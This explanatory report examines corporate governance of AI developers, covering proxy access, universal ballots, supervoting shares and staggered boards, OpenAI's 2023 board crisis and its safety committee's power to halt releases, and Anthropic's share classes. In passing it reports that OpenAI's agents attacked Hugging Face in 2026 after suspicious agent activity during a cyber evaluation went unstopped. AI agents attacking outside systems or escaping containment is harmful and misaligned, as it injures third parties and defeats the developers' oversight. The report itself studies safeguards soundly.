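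The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, tried to make access compulsory in 2010. Its rule had the same 3% and three-year requirements but allowed shareholders to nominate up to a quarter of the board. Two business groups sued, and the appeals court struck the rule down in 2011 because the SEC had not properly assessed its economic effects. Ginsburg wrote in the court's opinion that the SEC had only speculated that boards might choose not to fight shareholders' candidates, and had relied on two weak studies to argue that access would improve companies' performance.

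The court also objected that the SEC had not seriously considered how shareholders with special interests might use the rule. The court expected union and public pension funds to use it, and thought they might care more about jobs than the share price. A fund that nominated a director to slow down AI releases could face the same objection.

Companies could still adopt proxy access voluntarily, and shareholders could now propose it at individual companies. Public pension funds, led by New York City's, campaigned for it. The share of S&P 500 companies offering it rose from less than 1% in 2014 to 76% at the end of 2019. Some boards resisted. Netflix adopted it only after shareholder proposals for it had won majorities at four annual meetings.

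Shareholders fought for proxy access but have rarely used it. Gregory and colleagues found only two attempts through the end of 2019. In 2016 GAMCO, an investment group linked to the activist Mario Gabelli, nominated a candidate at National Fuel Gas. The company rejected him because its rules excluded investors who wanted to influence control, and GAMCO had pressed it to spin off some of its assets. The candidate withdrew within days. In 2019 a trust with 3.8% of The Joint Corp. succeeded, but its candidate had the board's support and won more than 99% of the vote. Neither case shows whether shareholders can use proxy access to elect a director the board opposes.

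### The universal ballot

The universal ballot probably helped challengers more than proxy access did. Before 2022, each side in a contested election sent out a card listing only its own candidates. Returning a second card cancelled the first, so shareholders voting by proxy had to choose one side's list. Only those who attended the meeting, or sent someone, could pick from both lists.

The SEC's *Universal Proxy* (2021) required both sides in contested board elections to list all the candidates on their proxy cards. The rule has applied since September 2022 and sets no minimum stake or holding period. A challenger must notify the company at least 60 days before the anniversary of the last annual meeting. It must also ask the holders of at least 67% of the voting power for their votes, though it doesn't have to win that share. If a founder holds more than a third of the votes, the challenger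 cannot reach 67% without asking the founder too.

A shareholder who generally approves of a developer's management can now vote against a single director, such as the head of a weak safety committee, and support an outside candidate for that seat. Under the old system, the shareholder had to return the challenger's card to do this, which often meant giving up votes for directors he wanted to keep. Critics told the SEC that mixing candidates this way could produce divided boards whose members lack complementary skills. The SEC was not convinced, because both sides can still warn shareholders about this risk during the campaign.

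According to Georgeson (2025), a firm that advises companies on shareholder votes, activists won 118 of the 181 board seats they sought in 2024 (65%) and 106 of 141 in 2025 (75%). Activists sought fewer seats in 2025 and may have chosen easier targets, so the higher success rate may not be due to the ballot.

### Supervoting shares

Winning over other shareholders does not help a challenger if one person already holds most of the votes. A supervoting share carries more votes than its economic stake would give it. The usual ratio is ten votes to one. Suppose that a founder owns a fraction *x* of the company, all of it in ten-vote shares, and that everyone else holds ordinary shares with one vote each. The founder has a majority if

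10*x* > 1 − *x*, so *x* > 1/11 ≈ 9.1%.

If the supervoting shares carry *k* votes each, the founder needs just over 1/(*k* + 1) of the equity.

| Votes per founder's share | Equity needed for a majority | Value at $1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | just over 50% | $750 billion |
| 10 | just over 9.1% | $136 billion |
| 20 | just over 4.8% | $71 billion |

A founder in this position makes decisions mostly with other people's money. If he delays a model and the company loses $100 billion in value, he bears about $9 billion of the loss and the other shareholders bear $91 billion. They cannot vote him out for that, or for rushing out a model and causing an accident that costs the company the same amount.

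SpaceX has given Elon Musk and other insiders shares that carry ten votes each. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the general vote regardless of how many new shares the company issues.

Founders can also use their votes to block changes to the voting rules. Gregory and colleagues describe a company whose chief executive controlled 84% of the votes, where a proposal for proxy access failed four years in a row and never won more than 9%. The other shareholders had only 16% of the votes, so if the chief executive voted every share against the proposal, a result of 9% would mean that most of the others supported it.

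Investors often complain about these structures but buy the shares anyway. In 2025, 41% of companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) takes these figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter. Ritter also found that technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founders of unusually promising companies can demand more votes because investors want the shares, so this difference is not good evidence that founder control improves performance.

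Index funds cannot get better terms by threatening not to buy a company's shares, because they have to buy the shares of any company that joins the index they track. SpaceX planned to list on Nasdaq, where a new rule lets very large companies join the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days. Whitehead argues in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future* (2026) that this obligation to buy also weakens the position of active fund managers who want to negotiate over governance.

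### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends the extra votes of supervoting shares on a fixed date or after a specified event. A charter might turn all these shares into ordinary ones seven years after the listing, or when the founder dies, leaves the company or sells most of his stake. Under Anthropic's clause, according to Lichtenberg, the founders' special share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained for 90 days in the entity that holds it. Whitehead reports that public pension funds and other institutions are lobbying for time limits.

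A fixed expiry date for supervoting shares gives shareholders certainty, but nobody can know what the company will be working on then. A founder who has resisted pressure to shorten safety reviews could lose his voting majority just as the models become most dangerous. Investors who expected this could wait for the date, and directors who wanted to keep their seats might start accommodating them beforehand. An event-based clause avoids this problem, but it can leave a reckless founder in control for decades.

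### Whether staggered boards are good for companies

Economists have argued about staggered boards for more than 20 years. Critics think directors who are hard to remove become complacent or put their own interests first. Defenders reply that protected directors can commit to long projects and hold out for a better price when someone tries to buy the company.

In *The Costs of Entrenched Boards*, Bebchuk and Cohen (2005) compared listed American companies with and without staggered boards. They measured value by Tobin's Q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. Companies with staggered boards had a substantially lower Q. The gap was several times larger than for some two dozen other provisions that favoured management, according to NBER's 2005 summary of the working paper. Bebchuk and Cohen claimed only "suggestive" evidence that staggered boards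 caused the lower value.

Their caution was sensible, because weak companies may adopt staggered boards to protect themselves from takeovers, in which case the low value came before the staggered board. Many of the early studies used data from 1995 to 2002, when few companies changed their board structure, so researchers could rarely observe the same company with and without a staggered board.

In *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited* (2017), Cremers, Litov and Sepe followed companies over a longer period and compared each one with itself before and after it changed its board. This method, known as firm fixed effects, removes differences between companies that don't change over time. They found no evidence that staggering a board reduced value. Staggered boards were linked to higher value at companies that innovated a lot or relied heavily on relationships with employees,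 customers or suppliers. The results held up in Massachusetts, where a law had required companies to stagger their boards, so the companies' own weakness could not explain the change.

Amihud, Schmid and Solomon (2018), in *Settling the Staggered Board Debate*, challenged both results. They added explanatory variables that Bebchuk and Cohen had left out, and concluded that these, not the staggered boards, accounted for the lower value. They then applied the method of Cremers and his colleagues to data from 1991 to 2013 and obtained similar results. But few companies keep the same underlying characteristics for 23 years, and a company may change its board structure because its circumstances have changed. When they split the data into two shorter periods, the effect of a staggered board was no longer statistically significant.

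Splitting the data also leaves fewer board changes in each period, which makes a real effect harder to detect. Cremers and Sepe have since published a response, so the debate is less settled than the title suggests. The average effect on value is probably small, or positive at some companies and negative at others. AI developers might be among the innovative companies that Cremers and his colleagues thought could benefit.

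Cremers and Sepe found no evidence that staggered boards help most at companies with many short-term investors, according to their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2016). Staggered boards should help most there if they work by protecting directors from impatient shareholders. Cremers and Sepe suggest that any benefit comes from preventing bad takeovers or reassuring long-term partners. Their work therefore gives little support to the idea that a staggered board would help an AI developer resist demands for a faster launch.

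### Whether insulated boards make AI safer

No published study appears to link staggered boards, proxy access or supervoting shares to how AI developers carry out safety reviews. Such a study would be hard to conduct because there are only a handful of large developers, they differ in many other ways, and they do not publish consistent records of how long each review took or who asked to shorten it.

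Research on how voting rules affect company value does not show how they affect safety. Tobin's Q reflects the harm a product does to outsiders only if investors expect the company to pay for it. If a developer skips a round of tests, gains $5 billion in value and exposes the public to $10 billion of damage that it will never have to pay for, its Q goes up. A voting rule could therefore be good for shareholders and bad for safety, or the reverse.

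Insulating directors from shareholders protects whatever the directors decide. If the safety team at a developer with a staggered board asks for six more weeks before a launch, shareholders who want the revenue cannot remove the directors in time to reverse a delay, nor can shareholders who fear an accident remove them in time to stop an approved launch.

Annual elections would make little difference to a single launch. The chance that a yearly meeting falls within any given six weeks is about 12%, and the deadline for nominating candidates would usually have passed. Removal without cause could be faster if shareholders could call a vote. Otherwise, the rules mainly affect how directors behave over several launches. A director who has supported three costly delays may worry about the next election, but on a staggered board it could be up to three years away.

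Whether protecting directors from shareholder pressure makes releases safer depends on whether the directors are more cautious than the shareholders. They may be, particularly at a public benefit corporation, where they can legally put its public purpose ahead of revenue. But founders may be more ambitious than their investors, and most of their wealth may depend on one company. By contrast, a pension fund that owns a small part of nearly every listed company would gain from a successful launch but would also lose if the model damaged many of the other businesses it owns.

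Pension funds have used shareholder votes for purposes other than immediate profit. New York City's pension funds directed their campaign for proxy access partly at companies that faced climate risks or had little diversity on their boards. The city's comptroller credited the campaign with pushing 62 companies to nominate 77 new directors who were women or people of colour. He was assessing his own campaign, and adding directors is easier than delaying a product worth billions. Still, the campaign makes it plausible that some shareholders would vote for more careful safety reviews if the rules gave those votes any weight.

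The usual proxy access rules could also exclude some of the best candidates for that job. They commonly bar anyone who has been an officer or director of a competitor within the past three years. This could rule out a former safety executive from a rival developer, who would know better than most directors when a review had been too short.

Making directors easier to remove would not guarantee caution. Whitehead points out that most of the banks that failed in the global financial crisis met the criteria for good governance on paper. Their directors still approved the risks. A board needs people who understand the evidence and are willing to act on it, and no voting rule can ensure that it has them.

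## The 2023 dismissal at OpenAI and the committee that can now halt a release

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors were better protected from investors than the directors on any staggered board. They oversaw a nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., which controlled the business that built and sold the models. Investors owned part of the business but had no vote on the nonprofit's directors, who chose their own successors. Yet when the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, staff and investors forced them to take him back within days. OpenAI has since given a committee of the nonprofit's board the narrower power to hold back an individual model.

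### How staff and investors reversed the dismissal

The board dismissed Altman on 17 November, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board needed nobody's consent, and no shareholder could call a vote to overturn the decision. Altman returned four days later, after what Stokel-Walker describes as an employee revolt and "huge pressure from investors".

Fried and Reiter (2026) write in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that the dismissal nearly wiped out OpenAI and its investors. In a summary of the paper, they explain that the board gave in after 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. If those employees had left, the directors would have kept legal control of a company with about 70 employees.

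Microsoft could afford to hire hundreds of researchers, which made the OpenAI employees' threat to move there believable. This gave Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, a lot of influence over the outcome even though it had no vote on the nonprofit's board. It might also have salvaged part of its investment by hiring the people who had built the models. OpenAI's other investors had no such fallback, so they had even more reason to want Altman back.

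Employees who owned equity had money at stake too. Fried and Reiter cite a *Harvard Law Review* note that calls such employees "superstakeholders" and expects them to care more about profit than about a company's social mission. OpenAI's staff may also have trusted Altman or thought the board had treated him badly. Whatever the employees' motives, the directors could not run the company without them.

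Altman regained his job and later his board seat. All the original directors left except Adam D'Angelo, who went on to join the safety committee. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, two of the company's most prominent researchers, eventually left to start competing AI companies.

### Why the board acted

Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal. Fried and Reiter still think the directors acted at least partly for safety reasons.

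Former director Tasha McCauley's testimony helps to reconcile the two accounts. "We did not have a high degree of confidence that we were informed," she said in a video shown in court in May 2026, according to Courthouse News. She was more worried because the nonprofit's mission was to create artificial general intelligence for the benefit of humanity, and she expected the stakes to rise. On this account, the directors doubted that they would hear about a dangerous model in time, even if they had no objection to any particular model.

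McCauley testified in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a rival, xAI. According to Piedmont Exedra, Musk claimed that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had abandoned the charity's mission to enrich insiders. He asked for tens of billions of dollars, the removal of both men and a reversal of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. His lawyers used McCauley's testimony to argue that Altman had prevented the board from doing its job.

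Other former directors questioned Altman's honesty, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026). Musk's lawyer told Altman during cross-examination that people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar. "I have heard people say that," Altman replied, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she left at the end of 2024 after the company disbanded two of its safety teams.

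These witnesses helped a competitor's case, and directors who lost a power struggle have reason to blame the winner. But they testified under oath about events they had seen firsthand. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury found for OpenAI on 18 May and that Musk plans to appeal. The case concerned OpenAI's charitable mission and its conversion, so the verdict does not settle whether the board had good reasons to dismiss Altman.

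McCauley's complaint would apply equally to a board with the power to halt releases. If executives leave out a bad test result, the directors will approve the model in good faith.

### How the safety committee gained its power

Dismissing the chief executive is a poor way for a board to get a few more weeks of testing. An early version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework offered a milder option, in which leadership would decide but the board would hold "the right to reverse decisions". *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, welcomed this because it gave directors an option other than firing the chief executive.

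In May 2024 the board created the Safety and Security Committee, which could only make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI (2024) announced four directors as its leaders: Bret Taylor as chair, D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Five senior technical staff also joined, including the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security. The committee's first task was to examine OpenAI's safety processes over 90 days, so Altman and the technical staff were helping to judge work that they managed.

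The committee's own recommendations led to a new arrangement that September. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes an independent committee of the board without Altman or other executives. Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. Together with the full board, the committee could now delay a release until the company had dealt with any safety concerns. It had already reviewed the safety assessment of o1, a model OpenAI released that month.

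| Date | Members | Power |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Four directors, including Altman, and five technical staff | Make recommendations to the full board |
| September 2024 | Kolter and three other directors | Delay a release, along with the full board |
| October 2025 | Kolter and three other directors | Require safeguards or halt a release; approve safety and security actions |
| September 2026 | Paul Christiano joins | No announced change |

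### The agreements with California and Delaware

Altman's removal and return also prompted OpenAI to seek a new corporate structure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, the Attorney General of Delaware, opened a review in October 2024. Delaware News notes that she represents the beneficiaries of Delaware's nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". After she and California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, intervened, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control.

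When OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI left the safety committee with the foundation and gave it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require changes "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". Shareholders' interests, and "any other interest" apart from the mission, may not be considered in these decisions. The agreement with Delaware contains matching commitments.

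A launch that needs the committee's approval cannot go ahead while the directors are still waiting for an answer, whereas if the committee can only halt launches, someone has to notice the problem and act before the launch date. The memorandum appears to grant both powers, but it defines the approval right as "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring. OpenAI had never published a full account of that practice.

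The foundation controls the company through its Class N shares, which let it appoint every director. Without the foundation's written consent, the company cannot create other shares that carry a vote on directors, apart from some already provided for in the agreement. An investor therefore can't make board seats a condition of the next funding round unless the foundation agrees. But the foundation's board may decide to give up its Class N shares. It would have to give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control.

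Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview carried in The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, that the agreements largely confirmed the authority his committee already had. But before the agreements, OpenAI could have weakened that authority through an internal decision. It now has to notify both attorneys general first, and it can end the agreement with California only with the state's written consent.

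Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, found it unusual for a nonprofit with a minority stake to oversee a company in this way. He expected the committee to play a "pretty active role", according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had campaigned against the restructuring, called the committee's power and the duty to consider only the mission "silver linings".

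### How a release reaches the committee

Suppose OpenAI's safety team finds a weakness in a new model's safeguards and wants six more weeks to fix it. The Safety Advisory Group recommends the delay, which Altman or his delegate can "approve or reject" under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. If the delay is rejected, the committee can still impose it by halting the release.

The committee first has to find out about the disagreement. Under the 2024 arrangement, company leaders brief it on the safety evaluations of "major" releases, so someone has to decide which releases are major. Even a modest update can be dangerous if it gives an existing model new tools or opens it to many more users. If nobody schedules a briefing on such an update, the committee may not hear about it until after the launch.

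Once a review starts, the committee has sources besides the leaders' briefing. OpenAI promised it regular reports on current and future models, reports on how released models behave, and contact with the safety and security teams. Kolter may also attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the same information as its directors. These rights make it harder for an executive to hide a dispute, though Kolter would still need to recognise from the board papers that an important test was missing.

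The early version of the framework dealt with this problem more directly. The advisory group would send its reports to the leadership and the board at the same time, so the directors would see a warning before the chief executive had decided how to present it.

The public sees much less. OpenAI publishes system cards, which describe a model's capabilities, risks and test results, but the committee's proceedings are confidential. Not For Private Gain points out that neither the contract that creates the approval right nor the board resolution that defines the committee's authority is public. OpenAI has also not explained which decisions it counts as matters of "safety and security", a phrase on which both the committee's approval right and the ban on considering shareholders' interests depend. If executives treat an earlier launch date as a commercial matter, it may fall outside both protections.

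The framework was also out of date. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) called it the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. But when Not For Private Gain examined it in September, OpenAI had not revised it since April 2025, six months before the restructuring. The framework did not mention that the committee belonged to OpenAI's foundation or that it could halt a release even if the model met the company's risk thresholds. OpenAI had said in August that it would update the framework.

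### Has the committee ever used its power?

When OpenAI restructured, outsiders had little evidence that the nonprofit ever overruled the business. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" for that reason. Soon afterwards, Kolter declined to say whether his committee had ever had to halt a release or require changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential.

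He answered under oath at the Musk trial in May 2026. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, in addition to the delays caused by its requests for more data, and that the company had not pushed back. This is the best public evidence that the committee works, and it is a good answer to Weissman.

Kolter did not identify the models, the dates or the length of the delays. He also had an interest in defending the committee he chairs. The lack of resistance could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has only asked for delays the company found easy to accept. A two-day wait for another chart would count as a delay, but it would not test whether the committee can withstand investors who want revenue, as a two-month wait for repairs would.

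After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company announced that the committee would oversee its investigation. OpenAI later paused some of its training and shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, attributes the decision to concerns raised by the company's researchers. Neither article mentions the committee.

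The committee's members may have taken part in the decision privately, or executives may have stopped the model before it reached them. Even then, the committee could have influenced the result, because managers who expect a refusal have less reason to ask for approval. But executives also had other reasons for caution after a summer of embarrassing incidents. The decision is therefore good evidence that OpenAI can hold back a model, though it does little to show who made it do so.

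### How independent the committee is

In early September 2026 the foundation had ten directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Later that month it added Christiano, a former OpenAI employee who founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to align AI with human interests. He had also advised the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026).

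Because Christiano is only an observer on the company's board, his appointment left nine of the foundation's 11 directors on both boards. He also joined the safety committee. If its other members stayed the same, three of its five members sit on the company's board and could outvote Kolter and Christiano. The agreements require two foundation directors to stay off that board, but only one of them has to sit on the committee, as its chair.

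Directors who sit on both boards must put the mission first on each, so the overlap does not give them contradictory legal instructions about safety. But a director who has just approved a budget based on an April launch may find it hard to keep an open mind about a request to delay the launch to June. The company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the yearly training for these directors.

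Shared membership can also be useful. Directors who sit on the company's board know its plans, can question executives regularly and may spot an unrealistic launch date months in advance. A committee of outsiders only would rely more on formal briefings, the weakness McCauley described. Kolter's right to observe the company's meetings gives him some of the same knowledge without a vote on its budget.

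Not For Private Gain says six of the ten directors have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Altman has invested in some of the company's partners and suppliers. Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a business that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. D'Angelo is the only committee member among the six. His company, Quora, runs a chatbot platform that is a major OpenAI customer. The committee therefore looks more independent than the two boards. Its chair is an academic with no vote at the company.

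The two finance executives OpenAI appointed in July 2026 strengthened a different part of the board. David Vélez founded Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, and Robin Vince runs the Bank of New York Mellon. Asianet Newsable, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, links their appointment to OpenAI's preparations for a stock market listing and reports that Vince would chair the audit committee. A company planning to sell shares needs directors who can check its accounts. Vélez and Vince also joined the foundation's board, where they may raise future shareholders' concerns in discussions about the mission.

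The committee's shortage of staff may be easier to fix than the overlap between the two boards. The company must give the foundation the personnel and services it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board decides how much is enough if the two disagree. The directors could use this right to get a few full-time experts to check test results for the committee. But most of these directors also sit on the board of the company, which would have to pay for the experts.

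### Can mission guardians do more harm than good?

Fried and Reiter use the term "mission guardian" for a person who can override investors for the sake of a company's mission and whom investors did not choose. Most critics expect guardians to do too little, because a company that needs money will eventually give in to its investors. Roberto Tallarita, for example, wrote after Altman's return that even creative governance structures would struggle to "tame the profit motive". Fried and Reiter worry that guardians may also do too much.

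Their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to give the brand a board of independent directors who chose their own successors. These directors could override Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission", and for about two decades the two sides settled their disagreements in private. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract.

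Customers boycotted Unilever in response, and several American states sold their holdings in it. The company's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion in the following months, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories it controls. The directors had harmed investors and brought about the sales they wanted to end, a combination Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

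They see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors put the investors' money at risk to remove a chief executive they did not trust. He came back, they lost their seats, and researchers who cared most about safety later left. Fried told Gioino that he thought safety had probably suffered. He was judging the result, not accusing the directors of being bad people or of doing the wrong thing.

Fried and Reiter think the 2025 restructuring does little to reduce this risk, because the foundation still appoints every company director and its committee can block actions on safety grounds. OpenAI's investors cannot remove the foundation's directors, whereas a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders can end its trust. According to Gioino, Altman selected OpenAI's current board, and Fried does not expect its directors to do anything reckless. But a governance structure has to work for decades,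 and their successors may be less cooperative.

Two cases are too few to estimate how often guardians fail, and each may have another explanation. If the independent review was right about OpenAI, the directors dismissed Altman because they had lost trust in him, which can happen on any board, and not to sacrifice profit for safety. Unilever's shares may have fallen for reasons unrelated to ice cream. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that they have few examples, and Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

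The safety committee can also halt a release, which is much less drastic than dismissing the chief executive, as the board did in 2023. Staff might threaten to resign over the loss of a popular chief executive, but few would do so over a two-month launch delay. Investors would lose some revenue, but the company would survive. If the committee blocked every new model for a year, however, employees and investors might revolt again, so Fried and Reiter's warning still applies to the most serious conflicts.

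Their account of the harm to safety also leaves out a possible, unplanned benefit. The crisis led OpenAI to restructure, which gave two attorneys general the chance to secure the committee's powers. OpenAI might have restructured anyway to raise capital, but it now has a formal way to stop a release, which it lacked when the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Whether OpenAI is safer overall depends on how much it lost when experienced researchers left, which outsiders cannot measure.

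Fried and Reiter also argue, independently of either case, that if one developer's guardians hold back a profitable model, a developer without guardians may release a similar one, and the public then gains little from the first company's restraint. This is a good reason for governments to set rules for every developer, but a weaker reason to remove one developer's guardians, because even a short delay can give the company time to repair a safeguard that its rival has never tested.

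### Does the committee act at the right moments?

The lawyer Andrew Goldblatt raises a different objection in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, arguing that OpenAI's structure creates real friction but "fires on the wrong triggers". Legislators designed the public benefit corporation for ordinary businesses that want to pursue a public purpose, and it protects their directors when they sacrifice profit for that purpose. OpenAI began with a public purpose and adopted the form to make profit legitimate, so the same protection can shelter directors who sacrifice the mission for profit.

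Goldblatt identifies two related problems. Delaware allows companies to excuse directors from paying damages for some poor decisions, including those a mission-driven company most needs to police. OpenAI's mission is also so broad that there is no clear standard for judging whether the directors balanced it fairly against profit.

The agreements answer part of this criticism. On safety and security issues, the company's directors are not supposed to weigh shareholders' interests against the mission, so a director who approved a risky model to protect the share price would be violating the charter. The committee can also halt a model's release without suing anyone for damages. But these safeguards work only if the decision counts as one about safety and security, and if someone can find out why the director made it.

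Goldblatt's point about gradual commercial pressure is harder to answer, because investors can influence the review without meeting any resistance. Suppose managers plan two weeks of safeguard tests instead of eight because the sales team has already promised a launch date. The model passes the few tests they run. No one asks for a delay, the Safety Advisory Group has no objection to record, and the committee receives a complete report on an inadequate set of tests.

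In June 2026, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by the company's agents to a cyber evaluation but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. The committee has authority over the development of models as well as their release, so it could have intervened if it had known enough. A rule requiring staff to notify the committee after any serious containment failure would give it a better trigger for review than a launch date.

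Kolter's committee does not have to wait for a formal dispute, though. Its requests for more data have already delayed models, so it sometimes looks beyond the first report it receives. Directors who routinely ask which tests the company dropped, and why, could detect the gradual pressure that worries Goldblatt. Doing this well would take more time than part-time directors usually have, so staffing matters more than it first appears.

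Goldblatt also compares how two developers responded to the US Department of Defense in February 2026. Anthropic resisted the government's demands at great commercial risk, while OpenAI did not visibly resist, even though he considers its safeguards for the mission more elaborate. He concludes that "leadership conviction, not corporate form" made the difference. A single comparison cannot establish this, because the companies had different leaders, contracts and commercial interests. Corporate form also affects who becomes a leader and whether investors can remove that person for a decision that loses money. But Goldblatt is right that giving a committee powers does not make its directors willing to use them.

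### Better than the earlier plans

Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, worries about the directors' divided attention but still thinks the settlement protects the mission better than OpenAI's earlier proposals would have. She told Stokel-Walker that those proposals would have left the nonprofit mainly to hand out charitable grants, with little control over the business. Under them, Kolter and his colleagues could have funded research into AI risks but not stopped OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model.

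Critics can reply that she compares the settlement with an especially weak alternative. Not For Private Gain describes the present safeguards as notably weaker than those in OpenAI's original structure, which also capped investors' profits. The cap reduced what investors could gain from a hurried launch, while a committee can only resist their pressure afterwards. But the original structure did not survive its first serious conflict with staff and investors, so its formal strength may be a misleading standard.

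The foundation also risks becoming the grant-maker of the earlier plans without anyone changing the rules. At the Musk trial, a lawyer asked Taylor whether the nonprofit employed people to research AI safety. Taylor answered that the public benefit corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and he called the foundation a "grantmaking organization". The company does carry out the research, but Taylor also chairs the board whose committee is supposed to check that work, and he left the committee out of his description.

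A stock market listing could put more direct pressure on the settlement. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the settlement. Investors would then be pressing to change who can stop a release, without having to object to any particular safety review.

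## Anthropic's trust, founders' share and board safety committee

Investors who wanted to weaken OpenAI's safety committee would have to persuade a foundation and probably two attorneys general. Anthropic has no parent organisation to protect it. Its charter divides control between the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors, and the seven co-founders, who hold most of the votes on other shareholder matters. Those who bought shares in November 2026 received a claim on the company's profits and a minority of those votes.

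The founders gained their majority late in the planning. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares the seven drafts of Anthropic's prospectus. In the first draft, the trust already elected most of the board, but the founders had no special share, so ordinary shareholders would have elected the rest. A later draft gave the founders a share with 50.1% of the general vote. This majority protects the company from impatient investors much better than the trust alone could, but it may also let the people who run the company overrule the trust meant to oversee them.

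### Five classes of shares

Anthropic describes five classes of common stock in its prospectus. Classes T, F and E carry votes but no claim on profits.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
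| F | A company whose members are the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

Google and Amazon hold Class N shares. A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its stake, the buyers would therefore get votes that Amazon never had.

Anthropic also plans to commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the stake would be worth $75 billion. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, on his blog thezvi, that the fund will hold Class N shares, so whoever runs it will have no vote in the company's elections.

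According to Mowshowitz, employees receive Class E shares almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. This gives more votes to employees who have pledged more of their stake and so have less personal interest in the share price, though they may still want it to rise for the sake of their charities.

### What the founders' 50.1% means

The number of votes attached to the Class F share changes with the number of Class A shares. If the Class A shares carry *A* votes in total and the Class F share carries *F* votes, then

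*F* / (*A* + *F*) = 0.501, so *F* = (0.501 / 0.499) × *A* ≈ 1.004*A*.

With 10 billion Class A votes, the founders' single share would cast about 10.04 billion, and if Anthropic issued another billion Class A shares, it would cast 11.04 billion. Founders usually lose voting power when their company sells new shares, which gives them a reason to avoid needing money. Anthropic's founders can raise any amount of capital without losing their majority. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that the company warned investors about this in the prospectus and said the arrangement could also make it harder to remove directors or complete an unwanted merger.

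The founders hold the Class F share through a company called the Founder LLC. Each founder who remains a member has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and a majority decides. While all seven remain, four of them can therefore direct 50.1% of the general vote. If the founders cannot agree, the share votes in the same proportions as everyone else's, as Legal 500 explains. For example, if 60% of the other votes favour a candidate, the share also splits 60 to 40 and does not change the result. Public shareholders therefore have the most influence when the founders are deadlocked.

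Class A holders together have 49.9% of the vote, but they include the founders, whose ordinary shares make up about a tenth of the company. If every share carried a vote, these shares would add almost five percentage points to the founders' 50.1% and leave everyone else with about 45%. Class N shares have no vote, so outsiders' actual share of the vote is probably a little lower.

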